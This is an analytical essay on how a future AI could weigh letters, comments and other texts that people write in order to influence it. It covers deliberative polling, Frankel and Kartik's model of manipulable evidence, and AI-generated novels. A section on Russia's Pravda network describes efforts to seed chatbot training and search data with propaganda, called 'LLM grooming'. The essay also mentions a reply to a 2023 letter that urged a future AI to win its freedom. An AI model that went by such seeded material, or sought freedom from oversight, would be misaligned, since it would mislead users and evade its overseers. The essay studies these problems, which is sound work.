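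The phrase "stand to gain" also covers two different situations. A woman who asks a future AI to revive her after her death gains if it grants the wish, but would gain nothing by pretending to want it. A woman who writes that her town deserves more help than its neighbours gains if the AI believes her, whether or not the claim is true. Rawls's warning applies fully to claims like the one about the town, but hardly at all to the request for revival or to most pleas for human survival, because having such a wish means having an interest in the outcome.

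Even for questions of justice, Rawls's filter may remove too much. Edward discusses an objection by the Princeton philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath. A person of colour has a strong personal stake in the principle that nobody should receive less consideration for being a person of colour, but also has excellent grounds for believing it. Kelly and McGrath therefore think it would be a mistake for that person to set the principle aside.

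Edward replies on Rawls's behalf that they could set it aside without losing anything. They could start with cases in which they have less at stake, such as a university that sacks one employee for her height, another for his weight and a third for a tattoo. A general principle that ruled out those dismissals would rule out racial discrimination too. Edward admits that this may not be enough for groups that have long suffered prejudice, who may need explicit rules.

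An AI could use Edward's idea as a test. The 2023 letter by Miller and his co-authors argues that a powerful AI shouldn't seize the property of its weaker makers. The AI could check what they wrote about cases in which they were the stronger party, for instance in relation to animals or poorer countries. Their view is probably a principle if they also held it when it would have put them at a disadvantage, and was probably a bargaining position if they didn't.

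Rawls's preference for confident judgments also has critics. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes someone with far-right commitments who also feels some attraction to equality, but without much confidence. Discarding this person's hesitant judgments would remove the ones that reflection might have strengthened. Ignoring the doubts in a letter could have the same effect, since a doubt mentioned only in passing may be the first sign of what the writer would come to think.

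People who have thought hardest about a subject can also be the most attached to a theory of it. *Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?* argues that the general public is a better source of judgments about particular cases than philosophers, because philosophers' commitment to principles taints their judgments. Turchin and Chakrabarti know a great deal about AI risk and simulation arguments, and what they say they want may partly reflect their theories about these subjects. An AI might learn more from a nurse or a bus driver who had spent a weekend thinking about what they want.

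### What people think after deliberating

The political scientist James Fishkin, now at Stanford, developed deliberative polling in the late 1980s and held the first such poll, in Britain, in 1994. According to *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025), the aim is to learn what the public would think if it had a better opportunity to consider an issue. This is a modest, practical version of two of Yudkowsky's conditions, knowing more and growing up "farther together".

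*Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek, 2026) describes one of the best-known examples, America in One Room. In September 2019, 523 Americans, chosen to be representative of the country, travelled to Dallas to discuss immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. They received balanced briefing materials checked by experts from both parties, talked in small groups with moderators, and questioned panels of experts who disagreed with one another. They answered the same survey before and after the event.

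| Proposal | Group | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forcing undocumented immigrants to return home | Republicans | 79% | 40% |
| A government bond for every newborn, paid out at 18 | Democrats | 62% | 21% |

These are among the most striking results, but Republicans and Democrats moved closer together on 22 of the 26 proposals that the organisers had identified as sharply dividing them, and significantly so on 19. Learning facts seems to have played a large part. Many Republicans had worried that undocumented immigrants paid no taxes and committed crimes, and learned that they pay substantial taxes and have low crime rates. Democrats learned what the bonds would cost. An AI relying on what these people said casually in August would have been wrong about what many of them wanted by the end of the event.

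Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, has since asked people about AI. Its *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* describes a poll in October 2025 on the rules in a Colorado law about automated decisions. The lab compared 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado with 340 people who hadn't deliberated. The comparison matters because opinions can change between surveys for reasons other than deliberation, such as the news.

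The following month, 503 people in the United States and India discussed AI agents, systems that act on a user's behalf. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that they favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were cautious about medical and financial ones, but were open to those too if there were safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before the agent completes an action. Considered answers like this are useful to an AI that is trying to extrapolate, because they often include the conditions under which the person would change their mind. A typical casual remark, such as "I'd never let a bot near my bank account", doesn't reveal whether the speaker objects to bots or to losing control.

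At the moment, an AI would probably do badly at working out people's considered answers from their casual records. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) tested this on a real South Korean poll from 2017 about whether to finish building two nuclear reactors. AI agents based on the records of real survey respondents read summaries of both sides' arguments and then debated in 83 groups of six. Among real participants who took a side, support for finishing the reactors rose from 57% to 59% after they studied the materials, and stayed at 59% after three days of deliberation. Support went from 47% to 44% in one set of agents and from 70% to 45% in another. Letting the agents debate wasn't consistently more accurate than having each of them think alone.

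A future AI may be far better at predicting what people would conclude on reflection, especially if it has their diaries and messages instead of survey records. Until AI can do this reliably, people's own considered statements are valuable because they contain the results of that reflection.

### Learning, rationalising or conforming

All this assumes that people's views improve when they deliberate. They might instead find better excuses for what they already wanted, as Fred did, or drift towards whatever the rest of the group seems to think.

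A big change of opinion doesn't settle the matter, because one-sided persuasion can cause one too. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) reports an experiment with 3,160 people. A single conversation with a chatbot that openly tried to persuade them moved opinion on an economic policy by the equivalent of 21 percentage points. Eight weeks with a chatbot that argued covertly whenever the topic came up moved it by 1 point. The people in the open conversation had thought about the policy, in a sense, but they had heard only the chatbot's case. If an equally good case for the other side would have moved them 21 points the other way, their volition has a lot of spread.

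There is some evidence for conformity. In *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026), people discussed policies in groups, some after preparing with an AI that helped them examine their own views. Discussion brought the most extreme opinions in each group closer together whether or not people had prepared this way. We can't tell from this alone whether people learned from each other or disliked being the odd one out. But this narrowing was greatest in the groups that had prepared with the AI, where people should have had a clearer idea of their own views. If they had merely been giving in to the group, one might expect the opposite. Overall, people who had prepared with the AI changed their minds about as much as everyone else.

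*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) offers a better clue because its participants deliberated without a group. In the experiment, 4,088 Americans talked with one of six language models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, about either policy proposals or travel. The 65 proposals came from four earlier deliberative polls. After about ten minutes, the average views of people who discussed policy had tended to shift in the same directions as in the polls. Those who talked about travel showed no such pattern. Each participant talked only with a model, so conformity to a group can't explain the direction of the shifts. Information and arguments probably explain a good part of it, though bias in the models may also have contributed.

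In the original polls, the average gap between Democrats and Republicans shrank by 0.31 points on a scale from 0 to 10. In the conversations with models it didn't shrink, and the overall spread of opinion grew slightly, although not significantly more than in the travel group. So people seem to need one another to converge. The cause could be conformity, or it could be meeting someone who disagrees with you and turns out to be reasonable. The difference in length could also matter, since the polls lasted a weekend and the conversations with models lasted ten minutes.

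Yudkowsky would count some of this social influence as legitimate. He doesn't want the AI to extrapolate the person you would become if you made all your decisions "alone in a padded cell", but he thinks the AI might leave out social influences that people wouldn't want counted. On that view, your volition includes changing your mind because an opponent had a good point, but probably not because everyone was staring at you.

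Rationalisation is harder to detect because surveys record what people chose and sometimes the reasons they gave, and a rationaliser gets the reasons wrong. The best check, which worked for Fred, is to compare the careful explanation with what the same person wrote when they weren't explaining themselves.

### Reflection in letters to AI

CEV, Frankfurt and Rawls all favour reflection of some kind, but whether a text is addressed to an AI has little to do with how much its author reflected. Someone could save the template letter from LessWrong to their phone quickly and with little thought, whereas Chakrabarti must have had to decide what he thought to revise the 2023 letter.

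An author can also reflect at length on the wrong question. Turchin thought hard about his message, but much of that thought went into what would influence a young AI. Someone who followed Cowen's advice to tell AIs what they treasure would instead have to think about themselves, and might discover things they would never have put in a diary.

Most letter writers also work alone, without the briefing papers and opponents of a deliberative poll. The 2023 letter at least appeared where people could argue with it, and Chakrabarti invited comments on his revision. A letter that has changed in response to criticism is closer to what Yudkowsky means by growing up together than one its author never showed anyone.

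An AI could therefore ignore whether a text is addressed to it and look for signs of reflection instead. Authors who have thought about their wishes tend to mention desires they would rather not have, say what would change their minds, and admit the drawbacks of their preferences. What they say should also be consistent with their other writing from years earlier or later. That consistency is hard to produce deliberately, but anyone who knew that an AI was looking for the other signs could add them.

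## What happens to the evidence once writers know it will count?

If people learned that an AI trusts writers who admit doubts, they would start admitting doubts. Economists call this Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart's remark in 1975 that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once people use it for control. Borrowers open and close accounts to improve their credit scores, for instance, and some sellers pay for fake reviews. Banks still need credit scores to judge borrowers, but a bank that trusted them completely would lend to whoever was best at manipulating them.

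Frankel and Kartik (2021), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, worked out how much weight to give evidence when people know the weight and respond to it. A reader that wants to see past the manipulation should give the evidence some weight, but less than it seems to deserve.

### More weight, more gaming

Suppose the reader wants to know how much each person cares about wilderness. Let n be how strongly someone's writing would express this if it had no effect on anything. Let g be their readiness to game, meaning how much they exaggerate for a given incentive. The reader sees only x, the strength of feeling on the page, and its estimate is bx plus a constant. Here b is the weight the reader gives the text (not the writer's bias, as in Crawford and Sobel's model). People know b, and they write:

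$x = n + m\,b\,g$

The number m measures how easily people can manipulate this kind of evidence. At a weight of 0, people write naturally because the reader ignores what they write, and at a weight of 1 the reader takes it at face value.

The formula follows if writers want a high estimate but exaggerating by $x-n$ makes them worse off by $(x-n)^2/(2mg)$. One more unit of exaggeration raises the estimate by $b$ but makes them worse off by a further $(x-n)/(mg)$, which grows as they exaggerate more. A writer stops when these two amounts are equal, which happens when they have exaggerated by $mbg$.

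If m is 1 and Fred has an n of 1 and a g of 2, he writes a 1 when the reader ignores such texts, a 2 when it gives them a weight of one half, and a 3 when it takes them at face value. Because g differs from person to person, a 3 might come from Fred or from someone who cares three times as much and never exaggerates. If everyone had a g of 2, the reader could correct for the exaggeration by subtracting the same amount from every text.

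The reader loses the square of the difference between its estimate and n. In Frankel and Kartik's worked example, n and g are unrelated, both have a variance of 1, and m is 1. The average loss is then:

$(1-b)^2 + b^4$

The first term is the loss from shrinking real differences between people, and the second is the loss from gaming.

| Weight (b) | Loss from shrinking real differences | Loss from gaming | Total |
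|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ignore the texts) | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.59 (best weight fixed in advance) | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.29 |
| 0.68 (self-consistent weight) | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| 1 (face value) | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A reader could arrive at 0.68 by trial and error. Suppose it starts by taking texts at face value, then checks some of them against what it knows about their authors. It finds that texts written under this rule deserve a weight of only 0.5. When it switches to 0.5, people exaggerate less, so their texts now deserve 0.8. Further corrections take it to 0.61, then 0.73, and eventually 0.68. It can stop there because a weight of 0.68 leads people to write texts that deserve that weight.

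The reader can do slightly better by committing in advance to a weight of 0.59. People then exaggerate less, and the best weight for their texts is about 0.74. Knowingly using a lower weight adds about 0.03 to the reader's error, but the error that would remain even with the best weight falls from 0.32 to 0.26. A small reduction from 0.68 always helps in this model, because slightly underweighting the texts adds very little error compared with the amount removed by the drop in exaggeration.

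In this example, avoiding the two extremes matters much more than finding the exact weight. Any weight from 0.3 to 0.8 loses less than half as much as either ignoring the texts or taking them at face value. Committing to a weight can matter far more in other cases. Frankel and Kartik show that if the people who exaggerate most are nearly always those with the lowest n, a self-consistent weight can be almost as bad as ignoring the evidence, while the best committed weight is nearly perfect. The loss is smaller if people with strong wishes tend to exaggerate more. With a correlation of 0.5 between n and g, the best weight in the example is still only 0.61, but the loss falls by half, to about 0.15.

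The best weight also depends on how easy it is to exaggerate. If m rises from 1 to 10, the best weight drops to 0.16 and the loss rises to 0.77, so the reader does only a little better than it would by ignoring the texts. Taking them at face value would produce a loss of 100. This case is becoming more relevant because language models have made it much easier to produce long, fluent and heartfelt prose.

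Frankel and Kartik consider only readers that multiply what they see by a fixed number, and a more flexible rule could usually do better. For instance, an AI could give less weight to the features of a text that are easiest to manipulate. In a letter, it would rely less on the adjectives and more on consistency with the writer's older work. Frankel and Kartik suggest that credit scores could rely more on how long someone has had credit and less on how much of it they are using now, if the length of their credit history is harder to manipulate.

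### Does pushing harder mean caring more?

So far, g has only made it harder to learn what the reader wants to know. But in slides on the same model, Frankel and Kartik (2020) say g could represent skill at manipulation, willingness to cheat, or how much a person stands to gain. The last might be part of what an AI is trying to find out. Someone who would gain a lot from more wilderness may push harder for it because they love wilderness more than their everyday writing suggests.

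Suppose that g consists entirely of such caring, and that the reader wants to know n + g. With the same variances and m = 1, the loss becomes:

$(1-b)^2 + (b^2-1)^2$

Taking the text at face value now results in no loss, because a writer who expects this writes exactly n + g. Ignoring the text results in a loss of 2.00, and giving it a weight of 0.59, which was best before, results in a loss of 0.59.

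This is a calculation on the model and not a result from the paper, but it agrees with one of the paper's extensions. Frankel and Kartik also consider a reader that wants a mixture of the two, with a share κ on g and the rest on n. They find that if n and g are unrelated, the reader should go below the self-consistent weight when κ is less than a certain threshold, and above it when κ is greater:

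$\bar{\kappa} = 1 - \frac{\sqrt{1+4m}-1}{2m}$

A target of n + g gives n and g equal importance, so κ is one half. To fit this target into their formula, we halve both the target and the estimate, which doubles m to 2. The threshold is then also one half, so the self-consistent weight is the best one, and here it is face value.

In real life, readiness to push probably depends both on how much people care and on their skill, time and money. The table adds a case in which half the variance in g comes from caring, which the reader is trying to measure, and half from skill, time and money.

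| What g reflects | Loss at b = 0 | Loss at b = 0.59 | Loss at b = 0.79 | Loss at b = 1 | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only skill, time and money | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.59 |
| Half caring, half means | 1.50 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| Only caring | 2.00 | 0.59 | 0.18 | 0 | 1 |

Ignoring the texts is never the best choice, and in the last two rows it is much worse than taking them at face value. A reader that didn't know which row applied might choose a weight of about 0.79, which doesn't do very badly in any row. But face value gets a perfect score only if m is exactly 1. If exaggeration were twice as easy, people who expected to be taken at face value would write n + 2g. Face value would then lose 1.00 even if g were only caring, while a weight of 0.74 would lose only 0.08.

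How much weight a reader should give strategic writing depends largely on whether effort shows how much people care or only what their circumstances allow. Effort may show that people care, since nobody has to write to an AI and people mostly spend their evenings on things that matter to them. But two people with the same wish can differ enormously in free time, education, money and interest in AI. If Fred writes one page during his only free evening of the month and a retired lawyer writes forty pages in a quiet week, Fred may have given up more to write his.

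A reader should therefore consider how much effort a text took, relative to the time and money its author had. This is much harder to observe than length, but there may be clues, such as what else the author was doing that month, whether they wrote the text themselves, and whether they gave up anything for the same cause elsewhere. People can also put effort into a text for reasons other than the wish it expresses. A timber company may write passionately about forest management because it stands to gain from the outcome, whether or not anyone there cares about forests.

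Frankel and Kartik also point out that a decision-maker should give evidence less weight if they regard gaming as a waste, and more if they find the effort useful. Letters could involve both kinds of effort. Writers could waste an hour making a plea sound more desperate, or spend it working out what they want, which is useful to them and to the reader. An AI could encourage the useful kind by giving weight to the results of reflection and none to intensity, though writers would then learn to imitate reflection.

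### Five thousand novels

Until recently, a large amount of text implied a large amount of human effort. Language models have changed that, as Aaron Silverbook's novels about helpful AIs show. In his proposal for the project, *Flood the internet with stories about AI being nice*, he estimated that training data contained about a billion words of fiction about AI, of which only 300 million were about well-behaved AIs. A language model could write a 100,000-word book for a few dollars, so he thought he could double those 300 million words for about $7,000. A person writing 1,000 words a day would need more than 800 years to add that many.

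The method didn't require much invention either. Aaron Silverbook took about 2,000 plots from chatbot summaries of popular older fiction and 3,000 from a collection of plot summaries. He added three random storytelling clichés to each plot in the second group. Readers sent in about 200 plot ideas, but most weren't detailed enough for the models to follow.

Alexander mentions this strategy on Astral Codex Ten. If an AI averaged the opinions in its training data, he writes, a few people would publish thousands of novels and everyone else would "drown in irrelevance". That applies to training, but a reader drawing conclusions about authors would learn little from the five thousand novels about how much Silverbook cares, because they are like extra copies of one letter. His proposal is better evidence, because in it he says the idea had bothered him for years and he would probably pay for it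 himself if nobody else did. He also thought any safety plan that depended on the internet being nice was "already doomed", so he evidently didn't expect much from the novels.

Counting authors instead of words deals with this case easily because Silverbook signed his work. An anonymous author with the same budget could invent five thousand novelists, each with a slightly different style and biography, and the reader would then have to work out that they were all the same person. (Agencies that invite public comments on new rules have a similar problem with mass campaigns.)

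Scoring texts for quality rather than counting them also has risks. In 2026 Brazilek and Tidmarsh offered $5,000 in prizes for texts that might make future AI more compassionate towards nonhuman beings. An automatic probe scored the texts for compassion. Contreras Malagón generated some texts with the project's tool, wrote two more by hand, and tested them on three AI systems, reporting that the highest-scoring texts had the least effect on how the systems behaved. This is one participant's result, but if it holds up, writers who learned to score well on the probe would fill the collection with the least useful texts.

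### A flood with no readers

The most ambitious attempts to publish in volume come from people linked to governments. The Pravda network (no relation to the newspaper) republishes pro-Russian material. According to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025), it has about 150 sites and writes nothing original. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) counts more than 190 sites and over 3.6 million articles in 2024. The American Sunlight Project, a group that studies disinformation, found the sites so unpleasant to use that it suspected they were meant for machines. It named the tactic LLM grooming, but in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, its researchers wrote only of a "potential intent" to influence chatbots.

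Researchers disagree about how well this works. In March 2025 NewsGuard, which tracks misinformation, reported that chatbots repeated the Pravda network's false claims in 33% of answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* found much lower rates in a test that April. Its researchers asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeatedly and from two cities. Of the 416 answers, 5% supported disinformation and 8% cited a Pravda site, often while warning that the claim was disputed. The researchers criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for using obscure ones, and for counting answers that identified a claim as disinformation. They think the chatbots cited Pravda mainly when hardly any other sources covered the subject, a gap they call a data void.

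Figures from newer studies vary just as much. In GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large each repeated contested or false Kremlin-aligned claims in about 70% of their 128 relevant answers, but GDI deliberately chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. In *LLM grooming, measured* (2026), Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies analysed 18,263 answers about Latvia's 2026 election from four AI assistants. They found sources owned or influenced by hostile states in 34.6% of answers in Russian, 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of these citations, and most of the rest were to openly Russian state media and institutions. The share didn't rise as the election approached, so the researchers mainly blame the way assistants choose sources, not a coordinated campaign.

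The wording of the question matters too. ISD, a think tank that studies extremism and disinformation, found Russian state-attributed content in 18% of answers to 300 queries. The rate was almost a quarter for queries designed to draw out pro-Russian views, and just over 10% for neutral ones. Even a low rate can mean many answers. American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that people in the EU see at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month, though the group had to combine survey figures with Google search trends to produce that estimate.

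These results are more compatible than they look. As Riddle, an outlet focused on Russia, argues about the first two studies, propaganda works best where reliable information is scarce, so a test that concentrates on neglected subjects will find a lot of it. The figures don't establish that the Pravda network has had much influence of its own, and the Latvian study is good evidence that it had very little on ordinary election questions.

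None of this research tested an AI that was trying to find out what people want, but such an AI would have a similar weakness. Three million articles would hardly change its view of whether people want to live, because it has so much other evidence. But they might change its view of what people want in a small region that few others write about. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) found that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur. If an AI didn't know who had written that text, it might mistake a government's wishes for those of Uyghur speakers.

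The volume of writing also would not show how strongly anyone felt. Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies* summarises Bloomberg's reporting on leaked documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions. One of its plans, aimed at Germany, involved more than 200,000 webpages and monthly quotas for influencing AI. Employees who have to meet a quota write the same number of pages whether or not they care about the subject, so g in the model is a budget here.

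The team behind TildeOpen responded by removing websites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from their training data. Giving these sites a weight close to zero is reasonable even in Frankel and Kartik's model, since copying an article costs almost nothing and the copy isn't evidence of what the person who posted it wants. The network as a whole is still some evidence of what people want, because somebody thought it worth paying for.

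### A motive to fight

If volume or intensity counted, people who disagreed would have to compete. Suppose two towns want opposite things from an AI, and each writes 100 letters. If one town writes another 100, the other has to do the same to keep up, and both have wasted their time. One of Yudkowsky's aims for CEV was to avoid this kind of contest by giving people alive today no motive to fight over the starting procedure.

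Letter writers have already begun to compete in a small way. One reply to the 2023 letter told a future AI to win its freedom. A commenter on that reply recalled adding a line to their own earlier letter, declaring all later attempts to communicate with AI invalid. The commenter had endorsed the 2023 letter, for consistency, but refused to endorse the reply. Somebody answered that this was the age-old struggle of "Don't listen to them, listen to me!" and compared it to the warning in Deuteronomy against adding to God's commands. Turchin's instruction to use only the version he has authorised is a milder example, and his 2017 text passes that authority to an unnamed person X if he dies.

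Such a line is good evidence that its author wants to be heard, but it gives the AI no reason to ignore anybody else. Yudkowsky has a useful test for demands like this. When someone advises him to hand them the world, he says, "I'll delete your name from any advice you give me". Without the name, the commenter's rule becomes "listen to one person and nobody else", which hardly anyone would accept without knowing who that person was. The same test applies to rules about how much each writer's work should count. Silverbook might be happy for his five thousand novels to count five thousand times, but he probably wouldn't want that rule for somebody who wrote as many about treacherous AIs.

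Yudkowsky also wrote that he would like to know that his own choices had played a part in the AI's extrapolation of what people want, but not in any understandable way that would "tempt me to manipulate my extrapolated vote". If the AI could model minds directly, a false letter would not affect the result, and the writer would have to change their mind to change it. An AI that relied on text would be much easier to influence, because writing that you are furious is easier than becoming furious. Since Yudkowsky suggested that stronger emotions should count for more, people would have a reason to claim more anger than they felt.

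If the weight given to this writing is secret, people can't tailor their writing to it as precisely, but a promise to keep the weight low can't discourage them either. Secrecy also requires people to trust a procedure they can't check. Yudkowsky preferred that everyday life under a superintelligence follow rules people could understand and predict.

### Choosing the weight afterwards

An AI that chooses its weight only after people have finished writing still faces the problem, because people respond to the weight they expect. In the first example, where g reflects only skill, time and money, suppose all writers expect a weight of e. They exaggerate by eg, and the best weight the AI can then choose is 1/(1 + e²).

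| Weight that writers expected | Best weight afterwards | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.59 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first row reflects the historians' argument for favoring texts that weren't written with historians in mind. If nobody expected a diary to influence an AI, the reader has no reason to discount it as an attempt to game AI, no matter how late the reader chooses its rule. The diary's author may still have exaggerated for other people. The last row applies to people who hoped that the AI would simply believe them.

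In the third row, sophisticated writers will realise that the AI is going to choose whatever weight suits the texts it finds, so they will expect 0.68, write accordingly, and turn out to be right. With these writers, an AI that waits ends up back at the self-consistent weight and gives up the small advantage of committing to a lower one.

Writers' expectations vary widely. Turchin thought his letter might work, Chakrabarti doubted his would, and most people have never considered the matter. In the model, these differences have the same effect as differences in g, because a hopeful writer with little talent for exaggeration can produce the same text as a skilled writer with little hope. So a late rule works well for old diaries and for authors who recorded what they expected, but less well for everyone else.

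A promise made now would have a different weakness, which is that the AI might not keep it. Suppose that today's developers announced a weight of 0.59 and people believed them. When the AI read the letters, it would find that they deserved 0.74, and breaking the promise would no longer make anyone exaggerate, because the letters would already exist. A search engine has a reason to keep such a promise because websites will respond to whatever it does next, but an AI that reads the letters only once does not. Competition also makes commitment harder. Frankel and Kartik note that one college among many would put itself at a disadvantage if it made too little use of test scores, and the same could be true of one AI company among several. Writers who doubt that the AI will keep the promise have no reason to exaggerate less.

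## How do courts and agencies treat statements written to influence them?

Courts and government agencies have more reason to treat statements consistently than an AI that reads people's letters only once, because people keep writing to them and can see how earlier statements were treated. In the United States, agencies invite public comment on proposed rules, and judges interpreting a law sometimes consult what members of Congress wrote about it. In both cases, many of the writers want to influence the result, and officials have had decades to work out how to handle this.

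### Why comments aren't votes

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a US agency that wants to make a rule usually has to publish its proposal and let the public send in "data, views, or arguments". It must consider the relevant points and explain the final rule. If someone sues, courts expect the agency to show that it answered any comment that raised a significant issue. ACUS's *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021) sets out these duties. (ACUS is the Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure.)

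Marcum and Paine (2026), in *How Many Comments is a Lot?*, note that the act doesn't require agencies to consider how many comments they received. If 100,000 people write to support a new standard for boilers, and one engineer shows that the valve it requires will freeze shut in winter, the agency still has to address the problem with the valve. Marcum and Paine, who both used to answer comments as federal officials, warn that a high total can hide the few comments that would help improve a rule. Regulations.gov, the website most agencies use, published about 46,000 comments a year on proposed rules from 2000 to 2007 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025, though the early records are incomplete. A few rules that attract organised campaigns account for much of the total.

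A contributor to the Center for Progressive Reform has argued that agencies should take mass comments more seriously as expressions of the public's views and preferences. ACUS deliberately left open whether they should. The answer probably depends on what the agency needs to know. An agency deciding whether to close a road to the beach can learn something from a thousand people who would hate to lose it, but if it needs to know whether a valve is safe, hearing that a thousand people want it to be safe doesn't help.

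### Eighteen million fake comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging companies for faster delivery. The New York attorney general's office found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake, according to an Associated Press story (Arbel, 2021).

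| Who produced the fake comments | Position | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Companies working for a broadband industry group | For repeal | More than 8.5 million |
| A 19-year-old in California | Against repeal | More than 7.7 million |
| Unknown | Against repeal | More than 1.6 million |

The two sides had nearly equal numbers of fake comments, but together the fakes outnumbered the remaining comments by about four to one. The industry group, Broadband for America, spent $4.2 million on its share, or about 50 cents per comment. Its campaign hired lead generators, companies that collect people's contact details for marketing. These companies copied names and addresses they already had and said the people had agreed to take part. One used details stolen in a data breach and posted online. The attorney general's office found no evidence that the broadband companies had direct knowledge of the fraud,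 but three of the hired companies agreed to pay $4.4 million in fines.

The organisers wanted a large number of comments even though the FCC had no duty to count them. According to internal documents, they hoped to give the FCC's chairman "volume and intellectual cover" for the repeal. A large total is useful in arguments with journalists and politicians.

Until September 2026, anyone who attached a file to a comment on Regulations.gov could say how many people it represented, up to 999,999, and the website added that number to the total it displayed. *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov* (Marcum and Haddad, 2026) describes a test of this on one proposal, whose count rose from 310 to over a million by the next day. Journalists had reported 500,000 comments on a proposal about research grants, when the true figure was about 164,000. Even the true figure is only about one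 comment for every 2,000 Americans, and commenters are not a random sample. The General Services Administration, which runs the website, has since removed the question from the form.

Frankel and Kartik suggest that a reader can discourage exaggeration by committing to give statements little weight. Letters to future AI pose a problem for this idea because most are public, and an author who also wants to impress journalists, donors or other worried people has a reason to exaggerate even if the AI ignores every letter.

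### Copies, machines and stolen names

ACUS issued its recommendations in June 2021, a month after the attorney general's findings. It distinguishes mass comments, which people send in large numbers, often in identical words, from computer-generated comments, whose content comes from software, and falsely attributed comments, which carry the name of someone who didn't send them. ACUS warns against treating all three kinds alike. Mass comments can be genuine, and Free Press' *Pro-Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public* records campaigners' worry that agencies would treat real people who sent a form letter like the forgers in the FCC case.

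For mass comments, ACUS recommends software that groups identical texts. Agencies can invite organisers to send one comment with many signatures, and can post a single example of a form letter as long as the total they report includes the copies. Agencies with the resources should also report separately how many comments were identical. This preserves both what a campaign argued and how many times people sent it.

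Agencies should flag computer-generated comments where they can, and people should be able to ask an agency to remove or anonymise a comment that somebody else sent in their name. An agency may still rely on a comment it knows is machine-written or forged if it discloses this. If the comment is forged, the agency should put an anonymised version on the record.

An agency that wants only the argument in a comment can reasonably ignore who signed it. A calculation of how much smoke a boiler produces is right or wrong no matter whose name is on it. The signature matters more when the comment depends on experience, as when somebody claims to have worked with these boilers for twenty years. An AI trying to find out what people want is nearly always in the second situation. However good its argument, a forged comment is not evidence of what the person named on it wants, although it may show what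 the forger's client wants.

### Campaigns since 2025

Schneier (2021), in *AIs and Fake Comments*, noted that investigators caught the fake FCC comments because they were fairly crude, and warned that AI could produce convincing ones in bulk. In June 2025, the air quality regulator for California's South Coast region received more than 20,000 comments against two rules meant to cut pollution from gas appliances. The comments came through an AI-powered platform called CiviClick, in a campaign organised by a consultant with ties to the gas industry, according to *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), a Los Angeles Times opinion piece that draws on the newspaper's own investigation. When the regulator's cybersecurity team contacted a small sample of the supposed senders, most of those who replied said they hadn't sent anything.

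Asking senders whether they wrote their comments is a good check because it works however well a machine writes. It also takes little work, since its accuracy depends on the size of the sample and hardly at all on the total number of comments. If 60 out of 100 randomly chosen senders deny having written, the share among all senders is probably between 50% and 70%, whether the agency received 20,000 comments or 20 million. The main weakness is that people who answer may differ from people who don't.

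The regulator's board rejected both rules, and the opinion piece presents this as a sign that the flood worked. It may have, but the regulator had already weakened the rules heavily and the gas industry was fighting them hard, so the board might have rejected them anyway. The FCC case is just as hard to interpret, because organisers who want to provide an official with cover for a decision presumably don't think he needs much persuading.

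Some comment campaigns still use crude methods. In spring 2026 the Department of Labor received about 47,000 comments on a proposal to make it easier for 401(k) accounts, a common kind of workplace pension, to include private equity and cryptocurrency. The Daily Beast's *Trump Busted Getting a Boost From Dead People* summarises a Bloomberg investigation that found more than 12,000 supportive comments followed five templates and arrived in almost equal daily numbers for a week before stopping. One carried the name of Danna Oderman, who had died the previous December. Her son told Bloomberg that the language was "nothing she would ever have used". Nobody has shown that AI wrote these comments. If AI had reworded each one, the templates would have disappeared, but investigators could still have found the suspiciously regular timing and the comments in dead people's names.

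The Paypers' *401(k) rule comments draw congressional probe call* reports that the department says it considers the substance of comments, not who sent them or how many there are. This is reasonable for its purposes, because five templates contain at most five sets of arguments, and those arguments are equally good or bad whether 12,000 people sent them or nobody did. But an AI estimating how many people would like cryptocurrency in their pensions needs to know how many people sent them.

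ACUS is now looking at these problems again. In October 2026 it asked the public to comment on how agencies process public comments.

### Notes left for judges

Members of Congress and their staff know that judges may read what they write about a bill. A law's legislative history consists of the committee reports, debates and other records of how it came about, and judges sometimes consult it when the law is unclear. In *Statutes*, a lecture he gave while serving as a federal appeals judge, Katzmann (2012) describes an unclear law that allowed a court to award "reasonable attorneys' fees as part of costs" to the winning side. The parents of a disabled child had won their case and wanted to recover the cost of an expert as well. Katzmann's court ruled that they could, but the Supreme Court later disagreed.

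From the 1980s, Antonin Scalia led the opposition to using legislative history, first as an appeals judge and then on the Supreme Court. He was a textualist, who thought judges should go by the words of the law. In a 1989 opinion that Katzmann quotes, he discussed a committee report that cited lower-court decisions. He was confident that few members of Congress had read the report, and that very few of those had looked up the cases. He said a staff member had added the citations, perhaps at a lobbyist's suggestion, mainly "to influence judicial construction".

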